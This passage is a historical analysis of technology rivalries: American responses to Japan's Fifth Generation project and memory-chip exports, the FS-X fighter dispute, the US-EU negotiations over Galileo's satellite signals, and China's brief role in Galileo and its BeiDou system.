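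American companies that shared research with rivals risked antitrust suits, in which a successful plaintiff could claim three times its losses. In October 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which required courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against any harm to competition and limited damages to actual losses for ventures that had registered. More than 173 consortia registered by 1991. MCC's budget was private money, so it is weak evidence of government policy, but the Act was a clear change in policy and cost the Treasury almost nothing.

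### How DARPA used the Japanese threat

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had wanted more money before anyone in Washington had heard of the Fifth Generation. He thought budget cuts in the 1970s had left American computer science with more talent and ideas than it could use. His suggestion reached Cooper in autumn 1981, just as MITI was announcing its plan, but Roland and Shiman treat the timing as a coincidence. DARPA wrote several versions of the proposal over the next two years.

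| Version | Proposed spending | Main justification |
|---|---|---|
| September 1982 | $648 million to $730 million over six years | Japan was aiming to lead the world in computing by the 1990s |
| May 1983 | $689 million for the first of two phases | Military needs, with the Soviet Union as the rival |
| October 1983 | About $600 million over five years | Defence against larger enemy forces, with commercial benefits to follow |

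The justification changed much more than the sum did, which suggests that DARPA had decided roughly what it wanted and was looking for an argument to sell it. Cooper and Kahn had each concluded that the Japanese were far behind the United States in AI and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper later admitted that he had used Japan "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress, and had travelled there to collect material for them.

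Cooper, DARPA's director, did not believe the argument about Japan's Fifth Generation, but Roland and Shiman judge that it did more than any other to sell the American programme to Congress. If Congress would otherwise have refused or cut the money, the Fifth Generation did raise American spending.

But Congress would probably have paid for much of it anyway. Reagan's defence budget was above $250 billion and rising quickly, so $50 million for computers was easy to find. The Pentagon had also begun a separate $320 million programme for military chips in 1979, two years before MITI's announcement. Japan probably had a weak accelerating effect, making the Strategic Computing Initiative somewhat larger or bringing it forward.

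Japan may also have influenced the content of DARPA's plan. In its May 1983 draft, DARPA promised a machine capable of 100 million logical inferences a second by 1990, the lower end of MITI's target. After that, DARPA paid little attention to Japan's progress. Federal deficit cuts reduced its AI budget in 1986 and 1987, midway through the Fifth Generation project. By the time Japanese engineers were building their final prototypes, DARPA had given up on machine intelligence and was moving the money to fast computers for scientific calculation.

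Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, describes a global race that lasted more than a decade. Britain joined with its Alvey programme in 1983, and the European Community followed with ESPRIT a year later. The term "arms race" describes the reaction better than it describes Japan's Fifth Generation project, which set off the race but was civilian and open to foreign researchers.

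### What Japan had actually built

When Reagan signed the appropriation, the Fifth Generation project was twenty months old and still in its preliminary phase. Washington funded its response on the basis of the project's targets, before the project presented its first results at a conference in November 1984.

The Fifth Generation project's results were too modest to have caused alarm. Japanese engineers built five kinds of parallel inference machine, but ordinary processors improved so fast that commercial workstations overtook the project's own. The software also disappointed. To make many processors work together, the designers used languages in which a program commits to one rule and cannot go back to try another, so they lost some of the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive. The main benefit reported in The New York Times' *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost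 Generation* (1992) was that hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands, had learned advanced computer science.

The Swedish computer scientist Tärnlund calls the project an "outstanding success" in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, a contribution to the final assessment, but Tärnlund had worked with the project's members and was hardly a detached judge. Tokyo College's *The Next Generation Computer* attributes some of the disappointment to American visitors who looked for their own field's goals in the Japanese work and did not find them. Both points concern the project as research, but it failed as a challenge to the American computer industry. The Strategic Computing Initiative did not produce an intelligent machine either.

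China did not object to Japan's Fifth Generation project and tried to learn from it. In March 1986 four senior Chinese scientists urged Deng Xiaoping to keep up with foreign high-technology programmes, among them Reagan's missile defence plan, Europe's Eureka and Japan's research policy. The resulting 863 Programme included a project on intelligent computers, and its planners at first took the Japanese machine as one of their models. By about 1990, what they had learned about it had led them to choose more conventional parallel computers instead. So an American ally's project helped speed up Chinese research, although it was one of several foreign examples and the American one probably mattered more.

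### Memory chips

Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips by the mid-1980s. MITI and five Japanese companies had shared research on making denser chips between 1976 and 1980, and by 1982 Japanese firms had around 70% of the world market for the newest generation of DRAM, the standard working memory of a computer. Prices collapsed in 1985. Intel, which had built its early business on DRAM, gave it up that year, and Texas Instruments and Micron were soon the only American companies still making DRAM for sale to others. In 1986 Japan passed the United States in worldwide sales of semiconductors of all kinds.

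The American industry asked for action under Section 301 in June 1985. Several companies also accused their Japanese competitors of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the price at home, and in December the Commerce Department opened a dumping case of its own. Japan could negotiate or risk high duties. In an agreement signed in September 1986, it promised to stop the dumping in the United States and other countries, and to help foreign companies sell chips in Japan. In a confidential side letter, it also acknowledged the American industry's expectation that foreign companies' share of the Japanese market would rise from about 9% to slightly more than 20% within five years.

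The two sides disagreed at once over whether the letter's 20% was a commitment, as American officials believed, or a hope that the Japanese had merely acknowledged. In April 1987 Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, television sets and power tools, because dumping had continued in other countries and the foreign share had barely moved. He lifted nearly half the tariffs that year as the dumping stopped. The rest stayed until 1991, when a new agreement stated the 20% target openly. Foreign companies reached it at the end of 1992.

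The agreement did not revive American DRAM production. Japanese companies limited output, prices rose, and by 1988 American computer makers were paying heavily for scarce memory. South Korea's Samsung, which the agreement did not bind, used the high prices to establish itself. The European Community complained that Washington and Tokyo were fixing the prices its companies paid, and in 1988 a GATT panel largely agreed. American chipmakers regained the lead in total sales by 1993, but mostly through microprocessors, where Japan had never been ahead.

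The US government also funded the industry directly. SEMATECH, a consortium that fourteen American companies formed in 1987 to improve manufacturing methods, received about $100 million a year from DARPA, which its members matched. This is a better example of acceleration than the Strategic Computing Initiative, because the money was new, it went to the field in which Japanese companies had beaten American ones, and the Pentagon's advisers had cited that defeat as the reason for the spending. But the net effect was smaller than the budget. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow later estimated that SEMATECH's members had cut their total research spending by about 9%, because they no longer had to duplicate one another's work.

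Foreign ownership became an issue too. In October 1986 Fujitsu offered to buy most of Fairchild, a pioneer of the American chip industry. The commerce and defence secretaries objected, and Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987. Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a company with French roots, and that had troubled Washington much less. In 1988 Congress gave the president the power to block foreign takeovers that threatened national security.

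### Ambitions and lost sales

The US government seems never to have asked Japan to stop or change the Fifth Generation project. American companies lost no customers to the research, so none had a complaint to file, and there was no loss for a tariff to offset. The United States responded only at home, where people who wanted funding or a change in the law used the Japanese threat to argue for it. In chips, by contrast, American companies with falling sales pressed for tariffs and quotas, and the government acted directly against Japan.

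The US treatment of TRON, a Japanese family of operating systems, supports this reading. Washington showed little interest while TRON was a research project. In 1989, when Japan was planning to put a version of it on school computers, the US Trade Representative named it a trade barrier because American software companies might lose the business. The school plan soon collapsed, although rivalry among Japanese manufacturers also contributed.

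The federal government would also do only so much for American industry. In April 1990 the first Bush administration removed DARPA's director, Craig Fields, who had been putting agency money into high-definition displays and into a company that Japanese investors were courting. Roland and Shiman attribute this to the White House's dislike of industrial policy. The Japanese threat in high-definition displays faded on its own. By 1992, The New York Times reported, Japan's high-definition television was reaching the shops just as digital technology threatened to make it obsolete.

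### The FS-X fighter

The FS-X fits this pattern less well, because Washington intervened before Japan had built anything. In the mid-1980s Japan's Defense Agency and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries wanted to design the FS-X themselves to replace the F-1, a Japanese attack aircraft. American officials, led by the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, urged Japan to buy or adapt an American fighter instead. They argued that an American fighter would be cheaper, work better with American forces and reduce America's trade deficit with Japan, which exceeded $50 billion a year. In October 1987 Tokyo agreed to develop a modified F-16 jointly with its manufacturer, General Dynamics.

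Here too, American companies stood to lose sales, though only prospective ones, if Japan designed the FS-X itself. Washington also had far more leverage than it did over computer research, because Japan relied on the United States for its defence and even a Japanese airframe would have needed an American engine. In the terms used here, Washington absorbed the project. Mitsubishi still led the work, but the design was based on an American aircraft and American companies did around 40% of the development.

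After pressing Japan to give up its own design, Washington nearly wrecked the agreement that replaced it. In 1989 many members of Congress attacked the agreement for giving Japan technology that it could use to build airliners. The Bush administration went back to Tokyo, secured about 40% of the production work as well, and withheld the software code for the F-16's flight controls. Congress then passed further restrictions, Bush vetoed them, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him.

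Japanese engineers wrote their own flight-control software instead. The aircraft, by then called the F-2, entered service in 2000 at several times the price of an F-16, and Japan bought fewer than 100 rather than the 130 or so it had planned. In December 2022, Japan chose Britain and Italy as partners for the F-2's successor, and the Pentagon publicly supported the decision.

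## Galileo: Washington's objections and the 2004 agreement

Washington intervened over Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, almost as early as it had over the FS-X. The Pentagon wrote to European defence ministers about the project in December 2001, before the EU had agreed to pay for any satellites. In June 2004 the United States signed an agreement accepting Galileo as an independent system, and the Europeans agreed to keep its signals separate from those American forces planned to use.

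### Why Europe wanted a second system

The American Global Positioning System (GPS) has been fully operational since 1995, and anyone with a receiver can use it for free. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive, which gives the distance to the satellite. It needs four satellites because it solves for four unknowns: latitude, longitude, altitude and the error in its own clock.

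The US military runs GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately degraded the civilian signal to an accuracy of about 100 metres, a practice called selective availability. *GPS versus Galileo* (Beidleman, 2006), a study by a US Air Force officer, reports that European governments had first hoped for an international civil system under the United Nations, but Washington would not give up control of GPS or help to run a second system. Europe had also begun EGNOS, which improves GPS signals but cannot replace them. GRIP (2021), a Belgian research institute, describes Galileo as the successor to EGNOS. The European Commission proposed Galileo in February 1999 and EU governments welcomed the idea that July, according to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to SEC(2004)640* (2004).

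Transport officials wanted a service that aircraft and ships could rely on. A faulty GPS satellite could mislead users for up to 30 minutes before operators corrected it, whereas Galileo's designers promised a warning within ten seconds. In 2000 a GPS fault left parts of Oklahoma, Kansas and Nebraska without a navigation signal for 18 minutes. European companies also had a commercial reason to support Galileo, since they held only about 15% of the market for satellite navigation receivers in Europe and 5% worldwide.

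These complaints alone would hardly have justified a new system. *The Galileo satellite system and its security implications* (Lindström and Gasparini, 2003), a paper for the EU's security institute, concluded that an improved GPS and a revived Russian system should together meet Europe's civilian needs. Control mattered more, and the Commission's transport department warned that without Galileo Europe would lose its autonomy in defence over the next 20 to 30 years, in a note that appears in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002). Officials said this less often in public and presented Galileo as a civil system under civil control.

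Many Americans did not believe the Europeans' argument about control. Washington had kept GPS running through the Gulf, Kosovo and Afghanistan wars, and *Galileo and GPS* (Lewis 2004) puts the chance that it would ever switch the system off for Europe at nil. American officials therefore suspected that the Europeans really wanted a commercial advantage or some control over US military operations. The Europeans could reply that past service did not guarantee future access, and the United States offered no such guarantee.

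### Three American objections

Washington's simplest objection was that Galileo would duplicate GPS, which was already free. The U.S. State Department saw "no compelling need" for it (*Media Note Explains U.S. Position on GPS-Galileo*, 2002). Galileo would cost an estimated €3.2 billion to €3.6 billion to deploy, and the Pentagon thought Europe should spend the money on its armed forces, whose weaknesses the Kosovo war had exposed. Washington was asking Europe to wait for a better GPS, but Lewis thinks GPS was improving too slowly for that to be credible.

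Washington's commercial objection concerned receivers and services. American companies designed and made more than 80% of GPS receivers in 2000. Galileo's private operator would have to earn revenue in competition with a free service, so Washington feared that the EU would force aircraft, ships or vehicles to use Galileo, or withhold the technical details that American manufacturers needed. The fear had some basis, since Beidleman quotes EU officials as saying that users in Europe would eventually have to carry receivers equipped for Galileo.

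The military objection concerned Galileo's Public Regulated Service, an encrypted signal for governments. The EU planned to transmit it on the same frequencies as the M-code, a new military signal the United States was adding to GPS. American forces could then not jam the Galileo signal without also jamming their own. They also worried that an enemy might gain access to the encrypted service, especially after China showed interest in joining the project.

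Europe could answer Washington's commercial objection by promising fair trade and its military objection by moving a signal, and still keep Galileo. It could satisfy the complaint about duplication only by abandoning the system, so an agreement that preserved Galileo depended on Washington not insisting on that complaint.

### The Wolfowitz letter and the word "vassal"

Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, sent his letter to the defence ministers on 1 December 2001, six days before EU transport ministers were due to discuss Galileo. Extracts in Space Daily's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) show that he wanted to "preclude future Galileo signal development" in the M-code's part of the spectrum. He asked the ministers to pass his concerns to their transport colleagues and to find out whether Galileo would have military features. He also wrote that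 "acceptable solutions can be found".

Lindström and Gasparini report that Wolfowitz recommended against deploying Galileo at all, but in the published extracts of his letter he asks only for a change of frequency, which Europe could make without giving up the project. General Richard Myers, chairman of the US joint chiefs of staff, likewise said in The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* that frequencies were the only issue and that the satellites themselves were a European decision. The newspaper attributed the letter to Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, but a British minister confirmed in Hansard (2002) that Wolfowitz had written it.

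The timing made the letter look like obstruction. On 7 December the transport ministers failed to agree, and EU leaders then postponed the decision until March. The Commission complained of "unjustified US action" and said its main purpose seemed to be to protect an American monopoly. The EU's transport commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, said that American pressure against Galileo had grown since the attacks of 11 September. *Europe GPS Plan Shelved* (2002) reported that officials said in January that this pressure appeared to have sunk the project. American pressure was probably not the only cause of the delay, because Britain, Germany and the Netherlands already doubted that Galileo would pay for itself.

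On 18 December, the day the letter became public, President Jacques Chirac warned that Europeans risked becoming "vassals" of the United States. He was giving a speech for the 40th anniversary of the French space agency, and Agence Europe (2001) reports that he was complaining about space budgets in general, because the United States spent six times as much public money on space as Europe did. Dombey (2001), in the Financial Times, also connected the remark to space spending. The warning is often quoted as a reply to Washington about Galileo, which exaggerates the connection, although Chirac did call Galileo strategic in the same speech.

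On 26 March 2002 the transport ministers approved €450 million for Galileo's development. Lewis suggests that Wolfowitz's letter may have backfired because it seemed heavy-handed. Wolfowitz had also appealed to defence ministers, who in most European countries had little say over a transport project. He may have expected them to have as much influence as the Pentagon has in Washington.

### How two signals can share a band

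A navigation satellite transmits a radio wave, called the carrier, multiplied by a code, which is a fast sequence of +1s and −1s that the receiver recognises. This spreads the signal's energy into a hump around the carrier frequency. A faster code makes the hump wider. The signals in this dispute have a carrier at 1575.42 MHz, and the existing civilian GPS signal's hump is centred there.

In binary offset carrier (BOC) modulation the satellite also multiplies the signal by a square wave, the subcarrier, which switches regularly between +1 and −1. Multiplying two waves produces one wave at the difference of their frequencies and another at the sum:

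cos A × cos B = ½ cos(A − B) + ½ cos(A + B)

The single hump therefore splits into two, one on each side of the carrier, leaving little energy at the centre. Engineers call such a signal BOC(m, n). The subcarrier frequency, m × 1.023 MHz, sets how far the humps move, and the code rate, n × 1.023 million steps a second, sets how wide they are. The figures for the final signals follow from the annex to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement on the Promotion, Provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (2008).

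| Signal | Modulation | Offset from 1575.42 MHz | Humps centred near |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS M-code | BOC(10, 5) | 10 × 1.023 = 10.23 MHz | 1565.19 and 1585.65 MHz |
| Galileo government signal, first plan | BOC(10, 5) | 10.23 MHz | 1565.19 and 1585.65 MHz |
| Galileo government signal, as agreed | BOC(15, 2.5) | 15 × 1.023 = 15.345 MHz | 1560.075 and 1590.765 MHz |
| Galileo open signal and future GPS civil signal | BOC(1, 1) | 1.023 MHz | 1574.397 and 1576.443 MHz |

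American engineers had moved the M-code away from the centre so that, in a war zone, US forces could jam the civilian signals an enemy might be using while their own receivers went on working. Under Europe's first plan, Galileo's government signal would have lain exactly on top of the M-code. If an enemy obtained Galileo receivers, American commanders would have had to either leave that enemy with precise navigation or jam their own signal as well.

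The Commission replied that two years of research had shown that the overlay would not cause unacceptable interference, and that international rules let both systems use the band. That may have been right, but it only addressed normal operation, and Washington's main worry was being unable to jam one system without jamming the other. The Commission conceded that selective jamming would be impossible, but said nobody would need to jam a signal that only approved users could decrypt. NATO officials doubted that Europe could guarantee that only approved users would have access, since an enemy might steal or copy receivers.

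The overlay also gave Europe some protection against American jamming, though European officials seldom advertised this. The Cambridge computer scientist Kuhn (2004) points out in a mailing-list post, *GPS versus Galileo*, that the United States would hesitate to jam Galileo if doing so disabled its own military signal. Lindström and Gasparini also report that Europe resisted an alternative, BOC(14, 2), partly because it would have let Washington jam Galileo's government signal unilaterally. So the dispute was partly about whether American commanders would have to consult Europe before jamming Galileo.

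The final choice put Galileo's humps 5.115 MHz further from the centre frequency than the M-code's. Their edges still overlap, because each hump extends on either side by its code rate (5.115 MHz for the M-code and 2.5575 MHz for Galileo's signal). But the M-code's energy falls to zero 15.345 MHz from the centre frequency, where Galileo's is close to its strongest, and Galileo's falls to zero at 10.23 MHz, near the M-code's peak. A jammer aimed at Galileo's peaks would therefore do much less damage to the M-code than under the first plan.

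The open signal caused a second argument. The Commission considered BOC(2, 2) and later BOC(1.5, 1.5), which would have placed the main humps about 2.05 or 1.53 MHz from the centre. These were still well inside the M-code's humps, but every BOC signal has weaker humps further out, and a wider signal puts more energy into that outer region. DefenceTalk's *Frequency plan puts Galileo on collision course with GPS* reports that American officials put the chance of interference 50% higher with the 1.5 version than with BOC(1, 1). The Europeans said the wider signal would be more accurate, but the Americans denied any difference in quality.

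### From opposition to bargaining

American and European officials had been discussing cooperation since October 2000, but in January 2002 the Commission complained that the Americans were avoiding serious discussion until they knew whether Galileo would go ahead. European governments had already secured the right to use the frequencies in May 2000, at a world radio conference in Istanbul. They had filed their claim in February 2001, which gave them five years to launch a first satellite or lose the claim. They still needed money, and ministers supplied the first large part of it in March 2002.

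Washington's position softened after that. Lewis describes American officials as first calling Galileo unnecessary, then proposing to make it a subordinate part of GPS, and finally accepting two independent systems. He says they recognized in 2003 that they could not stop it. According to a diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Galileo*, the American negotiator, Ralph Braibanti, told Italian officials in July 2003 that Washington accepted Galileo "as a reality" but would not accept any overlay. Italy's defence minister, who thought Galileo a waste of money, was surprised to learn that the Americans now supported it in principle.

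The order of events suggests that the European commitment helped cause the American shift, because arguing that Europe did not need Galileo became much less useful once Europe had begun to pay for it. Washington did not change its military demand, and it kept looking for allies against the Commission. In January 2003 Canada's foreign minister promised to "fully support the United States" in opposing the overlay until the Commission proved it harmless, according to Scoop's *Cablegate*. The American delegation in Rome hoped that Italy would argue the American case inside the EU, but the Italians insisted that the Commission was negotiating for everyone. American diplomats concluded that it would be hard to get Italy to break with the Commission.

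*US and EU Announce Progress on Several Issues over Galileo* (Times Higher Education, 2003) reports that the two sides found a modulation for the government signal that both could accept when they met at The Hague in November 2003. In *U.S., EU Working on Global Positioning Systems Agreement* (2004), the U.S. State Department said that the Commission's proposal would resolve its military concern. Some Europeans saw this as surrender. In *Written Question E-4078/03* (2003), Davies, a British member of the European Parliament, asked about press claims that Galileo might now be accurate only to within eight miles. That figure was implausible for a system designed to be accurate to a few metres, but the press was right that the Americans would be able to jam Galileo separately from GPS. The two sides agreed on the open signal in February 2004.

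### What the agreement says

Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, signed the agreement with de Palacio and the Irish foreign minister at Dromoland Castle in Ireland on 26 June 2004.

**Signal separation.** Article 11 of the agreement requires GPS and Galileo to meet "National Security Compatibility" criteria, which remain classified, and the annex lists the signals that comply. A side that wants to change a signal must notify the other, which has three months to object on grounds of national security or interference. An objection leads to consultations and a check against the criteria. The rule applies equally to both sides, but the criteria protect the ability to jam one system while still using another, which mattered far more to American forces than to European ones. The agreement's ban on interference does not apply locally in areas of military operations.

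**A common civil signal.** The same article commits both sides to BOC(1, 1) as the baseline for Galileo's open service and for the civil signal of GPS III, the next generation of American satellites. Under Article 4, each system will also broadcast the difference between its clock and the other's and use nearly the same map coordinates. A receiver can then combine signals from both systems and calculate its position with only two satellites from each in view, too few for either system alone.

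**Trade.** Under Article 5, each side must consult the other before it sets standards or requires anyone to use a particular system, but the article does not ban such requirements. Article 6 commits both sides to non-discrimination, and Article 8 commits them to publishing the details of their open signals. Manufacturers from either side can buy licences for the information they need to use encrypted commercial signals. These rules mostly do not cover the encrypted government service, so Europe could reserve the supply of equipment for that service for its own companies.

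Article 13 of the 2004 agreement creates four working groups, including one on security. It also forbids either side from passing the other's technology to a third country without written permission. AIN's *Agreement on Galileo seen as enhancing GPS* connects this condition with investment in Galileo by countries such as China and India. Disputes go to consultation instead of a court, though both sides keep their rights at the WTO. Either side can leave the agreement with a year's notice.

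The White House's *U.S.-EU Summit* (2004) presented the agreement as protecting allied security and improving the service for everyone. Both claims were fair, but each side also made concessions. The United States gave up its aim of making GPS the single world standard and accepted a rival it could not control. Europe gave up its plan to overlay a Galileo signal on the M-code, which would have protected Galileo against American jamming. It also accepted a slightly less accurate open signal than it had wanted.

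The common civil signal is better described as a compromise standard than as a European design that Washington agreed to adopt. Lewis describes it in the latter way, which would mean that the United States bandwagoned to a small extent, but Beidleman and DefenceTalk both attribute the proposal to the Americans. Beidleman adds that they appealed to European pride by presenting it as recognition of Galileo as the international standard, although Galileo would broadcast the signal first only because it was due to enter service several years before GPS III. In return, Washington also offered to look favourably on exports of space technology. AIN reports that Washington even supplied the atomic clocks on which Galileo depends. That cannot have mattered much, because the satellites that Europe launched carry European-made clocks, and Washington had less control over Galileo's parts than over the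 engines in Airbus aircraft.

### Did Galileo speed up GPS?

The end of selective availability is the best evidence that it did. In March 1996 President Clinton promised to stop degrading the civilian signal by 2006. He did so on 1 May 2000, six years early and a week before governments met in Istanbul to discuss frequencies for Galileo. Civilian accuracy improved at once from about 100 metres to between 10 and 20. Lewis attributes the decision partly to the threat of Galileo and to a fear that degrading the signal encouraged other countries to build their own systems.

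Washington had other reasons to end the deliberate GPS error early. Commercial users wanted better accuracy, and many could already correct the error using ground stations. The US military could also deny GPS to an enemy in a limited area, so it no longer needed to degrade the signal worldwide. Galileo probably brought forward a change Washington had already decided to make. The United States gave up very little by making it, and Europe still went ahead with Galileo.

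The evidence from GPS modernisation is weaker. In September 2000 the United States decided to refit 12 satellites with the M-code and a second civilian signal. Beidleman says this brought modernisation forward by about eight years, and treats it as part of an attempt to make Galileo unnecessary. But Vice President Al Gore had announced the second civilian signal in March 1998 and a third in January 1999, both before the Commission formally proposed Galileo. The M-code met a military need that would have existed without Galileo.

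Washington's later budget decisions also suggest that it was not hurrying to match Galileo. Rumsfeld asked about launching GPS III in 2010 instead of 2012 and learned that it would cost an extra $300 million through 2009. The Air Force advised against buying improvements early, and in late 2003 Pentagon officials considered delaying another set of satellites to free $220 million for other uses. By then Europe had committed to Galileo, and American analysts expected it to offer a better civilian service for several years. The first GPS III satellite was not launched until December 2018. Galileo's delays may have reduced the pressure, since its first services began in December 2016 instead of 2008.

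### The two systems today

Most new smartphones use GPS and Galileo together, which helps particularly in cities, where buildings hide part of the sky. In 2007 the United States and the European Union refined their common civil signal by moving a small share of its power further from the centre frequency, which recovered some of the accuracy Europe had given up. The US Federal Communications Commission did not authorise receivers in the United States to use Galileo's open signals until 2018.

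The military separation also remains. American forces can try to jam Galileo in a war zone and keep using the M-code, while European governments have an encrypted service they can use without the Pentagon's permission. Europe has still needed American help to maintain the system. In 2024, SpaceX launched four Galileo satellites from Florida because Europe had lost access to Russian rockets and its own Ariane 6 was late.

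## China's entry into Galileo, its exclusion and BeiDou

China reacted to Galileo by joining it. On 30 October 2003, while the US and the EU were still arguing over frequencies, the EU and China signed a cooperation agreement. A year later a Chinese state body became the first non-European member of the Galileo Joint Undertaking, which managed the system's development. The Chinese body lost that place at the end of 2006. By then China was preparing its own global navigation system, BeiDou (also called Compass), on some of the same frequencies as Galileo.

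### The money and the work

China pledged €200 million, about 6% of the €3.3 billion that the European Commission had estimated for building Galileo. Times Higher Education reported that €70 million would support Chinese work during development and €130 million would follow when Europe deployed the satellites. Only €5 million went to the Joint Undertaking's capital. The rest was for Chinese industry, and China never provided all of it, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009). Europe therefore gained little cash and hoped mainly for customers, since Chinese companies would develop products that used Galileo's signals.

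The National Remote Sensing Centre of China, which held the Chinese share, sent three experts to the Joint Undertaking's office in Brussels and hired a state company called China Galileo Industries. FlightGlobal reported that one of the company's owners was China Aerospace Science and Technology, which also builds BeiDou's satellites. The first three contracts, in July 2005, included a land transport system and better navigation for fishing vessels, according to Taipei Times (2005). China also agreed to supply search-and-rescue equipment for Galileo's first four test satellites.

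Beijing had several aims in joining Galileo. People's Daily's *China Joins EU Space Program To Break US GPS Monopoly* (2003) gives one in its title. According to Dinerman's *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay*, China also wanted to launch as many Galileo satellites as possible on its own rockets and to learn how to build a modern navigation system. Membership also brought China closer to Europe just after France and Germany had fallen out with Washington over Iraq, and Beijing hoped the EU would end its arms embargo on China.

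The Council of the European Union's *Cooperation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2003) did not give China access to Galileo's encrypted government signal, but it left open the possibility of access under a separate agreement. The two sides also recognised the "advanced state" of China's satellite navigation, and promised to exchange information about their frequency claims and to seek suitable frequencies for both systems. European governments therefore knew from the start that China had a system and meant to keep it, although in 2003 it was small and regional.

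### Why Europe shut China out

The Joint Undertaking was due to close at the end of 2006 and hand Galileo to a new Supervisory Authority, which would also help oversee the encrypted signal. That signal was for European security services and armed forces, and no government outside Europe would have access to it. When EU transport ministers discussed China's role in June 2006, SpaceNews reported an emerging consensus that China could not join the new body. Israel, a close American partner that had joined the Joint Undertaking in 2005, also lost its place, so an American demand about China was probably not the main reason for China's exclusion.

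China lost its chance of the larger contracts for a different reason. The EU had expected private companies to pay two-thirds of the cost of deployment, but negotiations with them stalled in early 2007 and the EU decided to pay for all of it with public money. This gave European governments a strong reason to keep the work at home. In July 2008 the Commission began to invite bids for the main contracts for satellites, launches and ground systems, and European companies won them. No Galileo satellite has flown on a Chinese rocket. American export rules would have prevented such a launch anyway for any satellite that contained controlled American parts.

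Washington had objected to China's entry from the beginning. It opposed sharing technology with both civilian and military uses, according to eoPortal, a reference site on satellites. But the US-EU agreement of June 2004 restricted only the transfer of American technology, so Europe could still share its own with China.

The quarrel over the arms embargo then made such sharing much harder to defend. European governments had stopped arms sales to China in June 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square. From late 2003 President Chirac and the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, pressed the EU to resume sales, and in December 2004 EU leaders asked for preparations to be finished within six months. In February 2005 the US House of Representatives condemned the plan by 411 votes to 3, and President Bush warned in Brussels that it could change the military balance between China and Taiwan.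 Members of Congress threatened to restrict defence exports to Europe. In March China passed a law authorising force against Taiwan if it moved towards secession. European support for lifting the embargo faded, and the embargo is still in place.

Missiles rely on precise navigation, so anyone who opposed selling arms to China had the same reason to deny it Galileo's encrypted signal. The quarrel over arms sales probably ended whatever chance China had of getting the separate agreement it needed to use that signal. Civilian cooperation continued, and the first Chinese contracts came four months after the Taiwan law. American pressure seems to have reinforced a decision that the Europeans had enough reasons of their own to make.

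### The overlapping signals

In spring 2006, before the ministers met, Chinese officials told European governments that Compass would be a global system with 24 satellites in medium Earth orbit, and that its encrypted signal would use the same frequencies as Galileo's. France had once wanted Galileo to overlap the American M-code in the same way. Some European officials suspected that Beijing was using the threat of overlap to bargain for access to Galileo's encrypted service.

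The signals are very close together. The first BeiDou satellite in medium orbit transmitted at 1561.098 and 1589.742 MHz, in each case only 1.023 MHz from the centre of one of the humps of Galileo's government signal. With each hump extending by its code rate on either side, the lower pair cover these ranges:

- lower BeiDou hump: 1561.098 ± 2.046, or about 1559.05 to 1563.14 MHz
- lower Galileo hump: 1560.075 ± 2.5575, or about 1557.52 to 1562.63 MHz

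The two signals overlap across about 3.58 MHz, or seven-eighths of the width of the Chinese hump. A jammer aimed at either signal would therefore hit both.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, works on a first-come basis. A country files a claim and must start using the frequency within a set period, and later systems must not cause harmful interference to earlier ones. Europe secured its claim by launching a test satellite, GIOVE-A, on 28 December 2005. China secured its claim with a satellite launched on 14 April 2007, according to Ran (2012), *Development of the BeiDou Navigation Satellite System*. By Chinese accounts, China had filed in April 2000, before Europe, and the satellite's signal arrived only hours before the claim would have lapsed.

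Europe transmitted first, but China may have filed first. The order mattered little, because the rule deals with interference and neither side alleged any. The EU's complaint was about jamming. *Galileo's View on Compatibility*, a 2010 presentation by European GNSS Programmes, argued that national security required separating Galileo's government signal from all others. Washington had used the same argument against the EU before 2004.

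China would not move its signals. The two sides discussed the problem at a UN meeting in California in December 2008. According to a leaked US diplomatic cable, WikiLeaks' *Cable 09BRUSSELS1153* (2009), the Commission expected 2009 to be a "major test" of cooperation. In September 2012 an EU-China summit agreed on further talks under ITU rules, but an ITU official told SpaceNews that the organisation could offer a forum and had no mandate to settle the dispute. By then BeiDou had 11 satellites in orbit and Galileo two, and changing signals would have been expensive for both. Chinese engineers' published plans for the later global version of BeiDou put the encrypted signal's peaks at the same two frequencies, so the overlap remains.

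Europe had much less leverage over Beijing than Washington had had over Europe. The United States had threatened to end all cooperation on satellite navigation, and most EU countries belonged to NATO and planned to use the M-code. China had no plans to rely on Galileo's encrypted signal, and the EU was already removing China from the project's management, so the EU had little left to withhold.

The damage to Galileo was smaller than some commentary suggested. Galileo's government signal still works despite its overlap with BeiDou, though The Space Review called it "pretty much useless for military purposes" without China's permission. The overlap discourages China from jamming Galileo as much as it discourages Europe from jamming BeiDou. The commercial worry was more concrete in 2006, when SpaceNews thought the overlap might put off government users. The companies then hoping to run Galileo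 needed €600 million a year in revenue and expected about 20% of it, which would be €120 million, to come from those users.

### Was BeiDou a response to exclusion?

China's first version of BeiDou could not replace Galileo or GPS. A ground station sent a signal through two satellites to the user's terminal, which had to reply. The station worked out the distance to each satellite, took the user's height from a stored map and sent the user's position back. This design needed very few satellites, but it could serve only a limited number of users at once, and soldiers had to transmit to get their position. In a passive system such as GPS, the user's device only receives signals. The question is when China decided to build a passive system, and when it decided to make that system global.

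| Date | China and Galileo | BeiDou |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | | China starts the first regional system |
| 1999 | The Commission proposes Galileo | China begins to study a passive system |
| October 2003 | China and the EU sign their agreement | Three satellites of the first system are in orbit |
| 2004 | China joins the Joint Undertaking | Construction of the passive system begins |
| June 2006 | EU ministers move towards excluding China | A Swiss supplier has an order for 18 to 20 atomic clocks |
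| End of 2006 | China's membership ends | |
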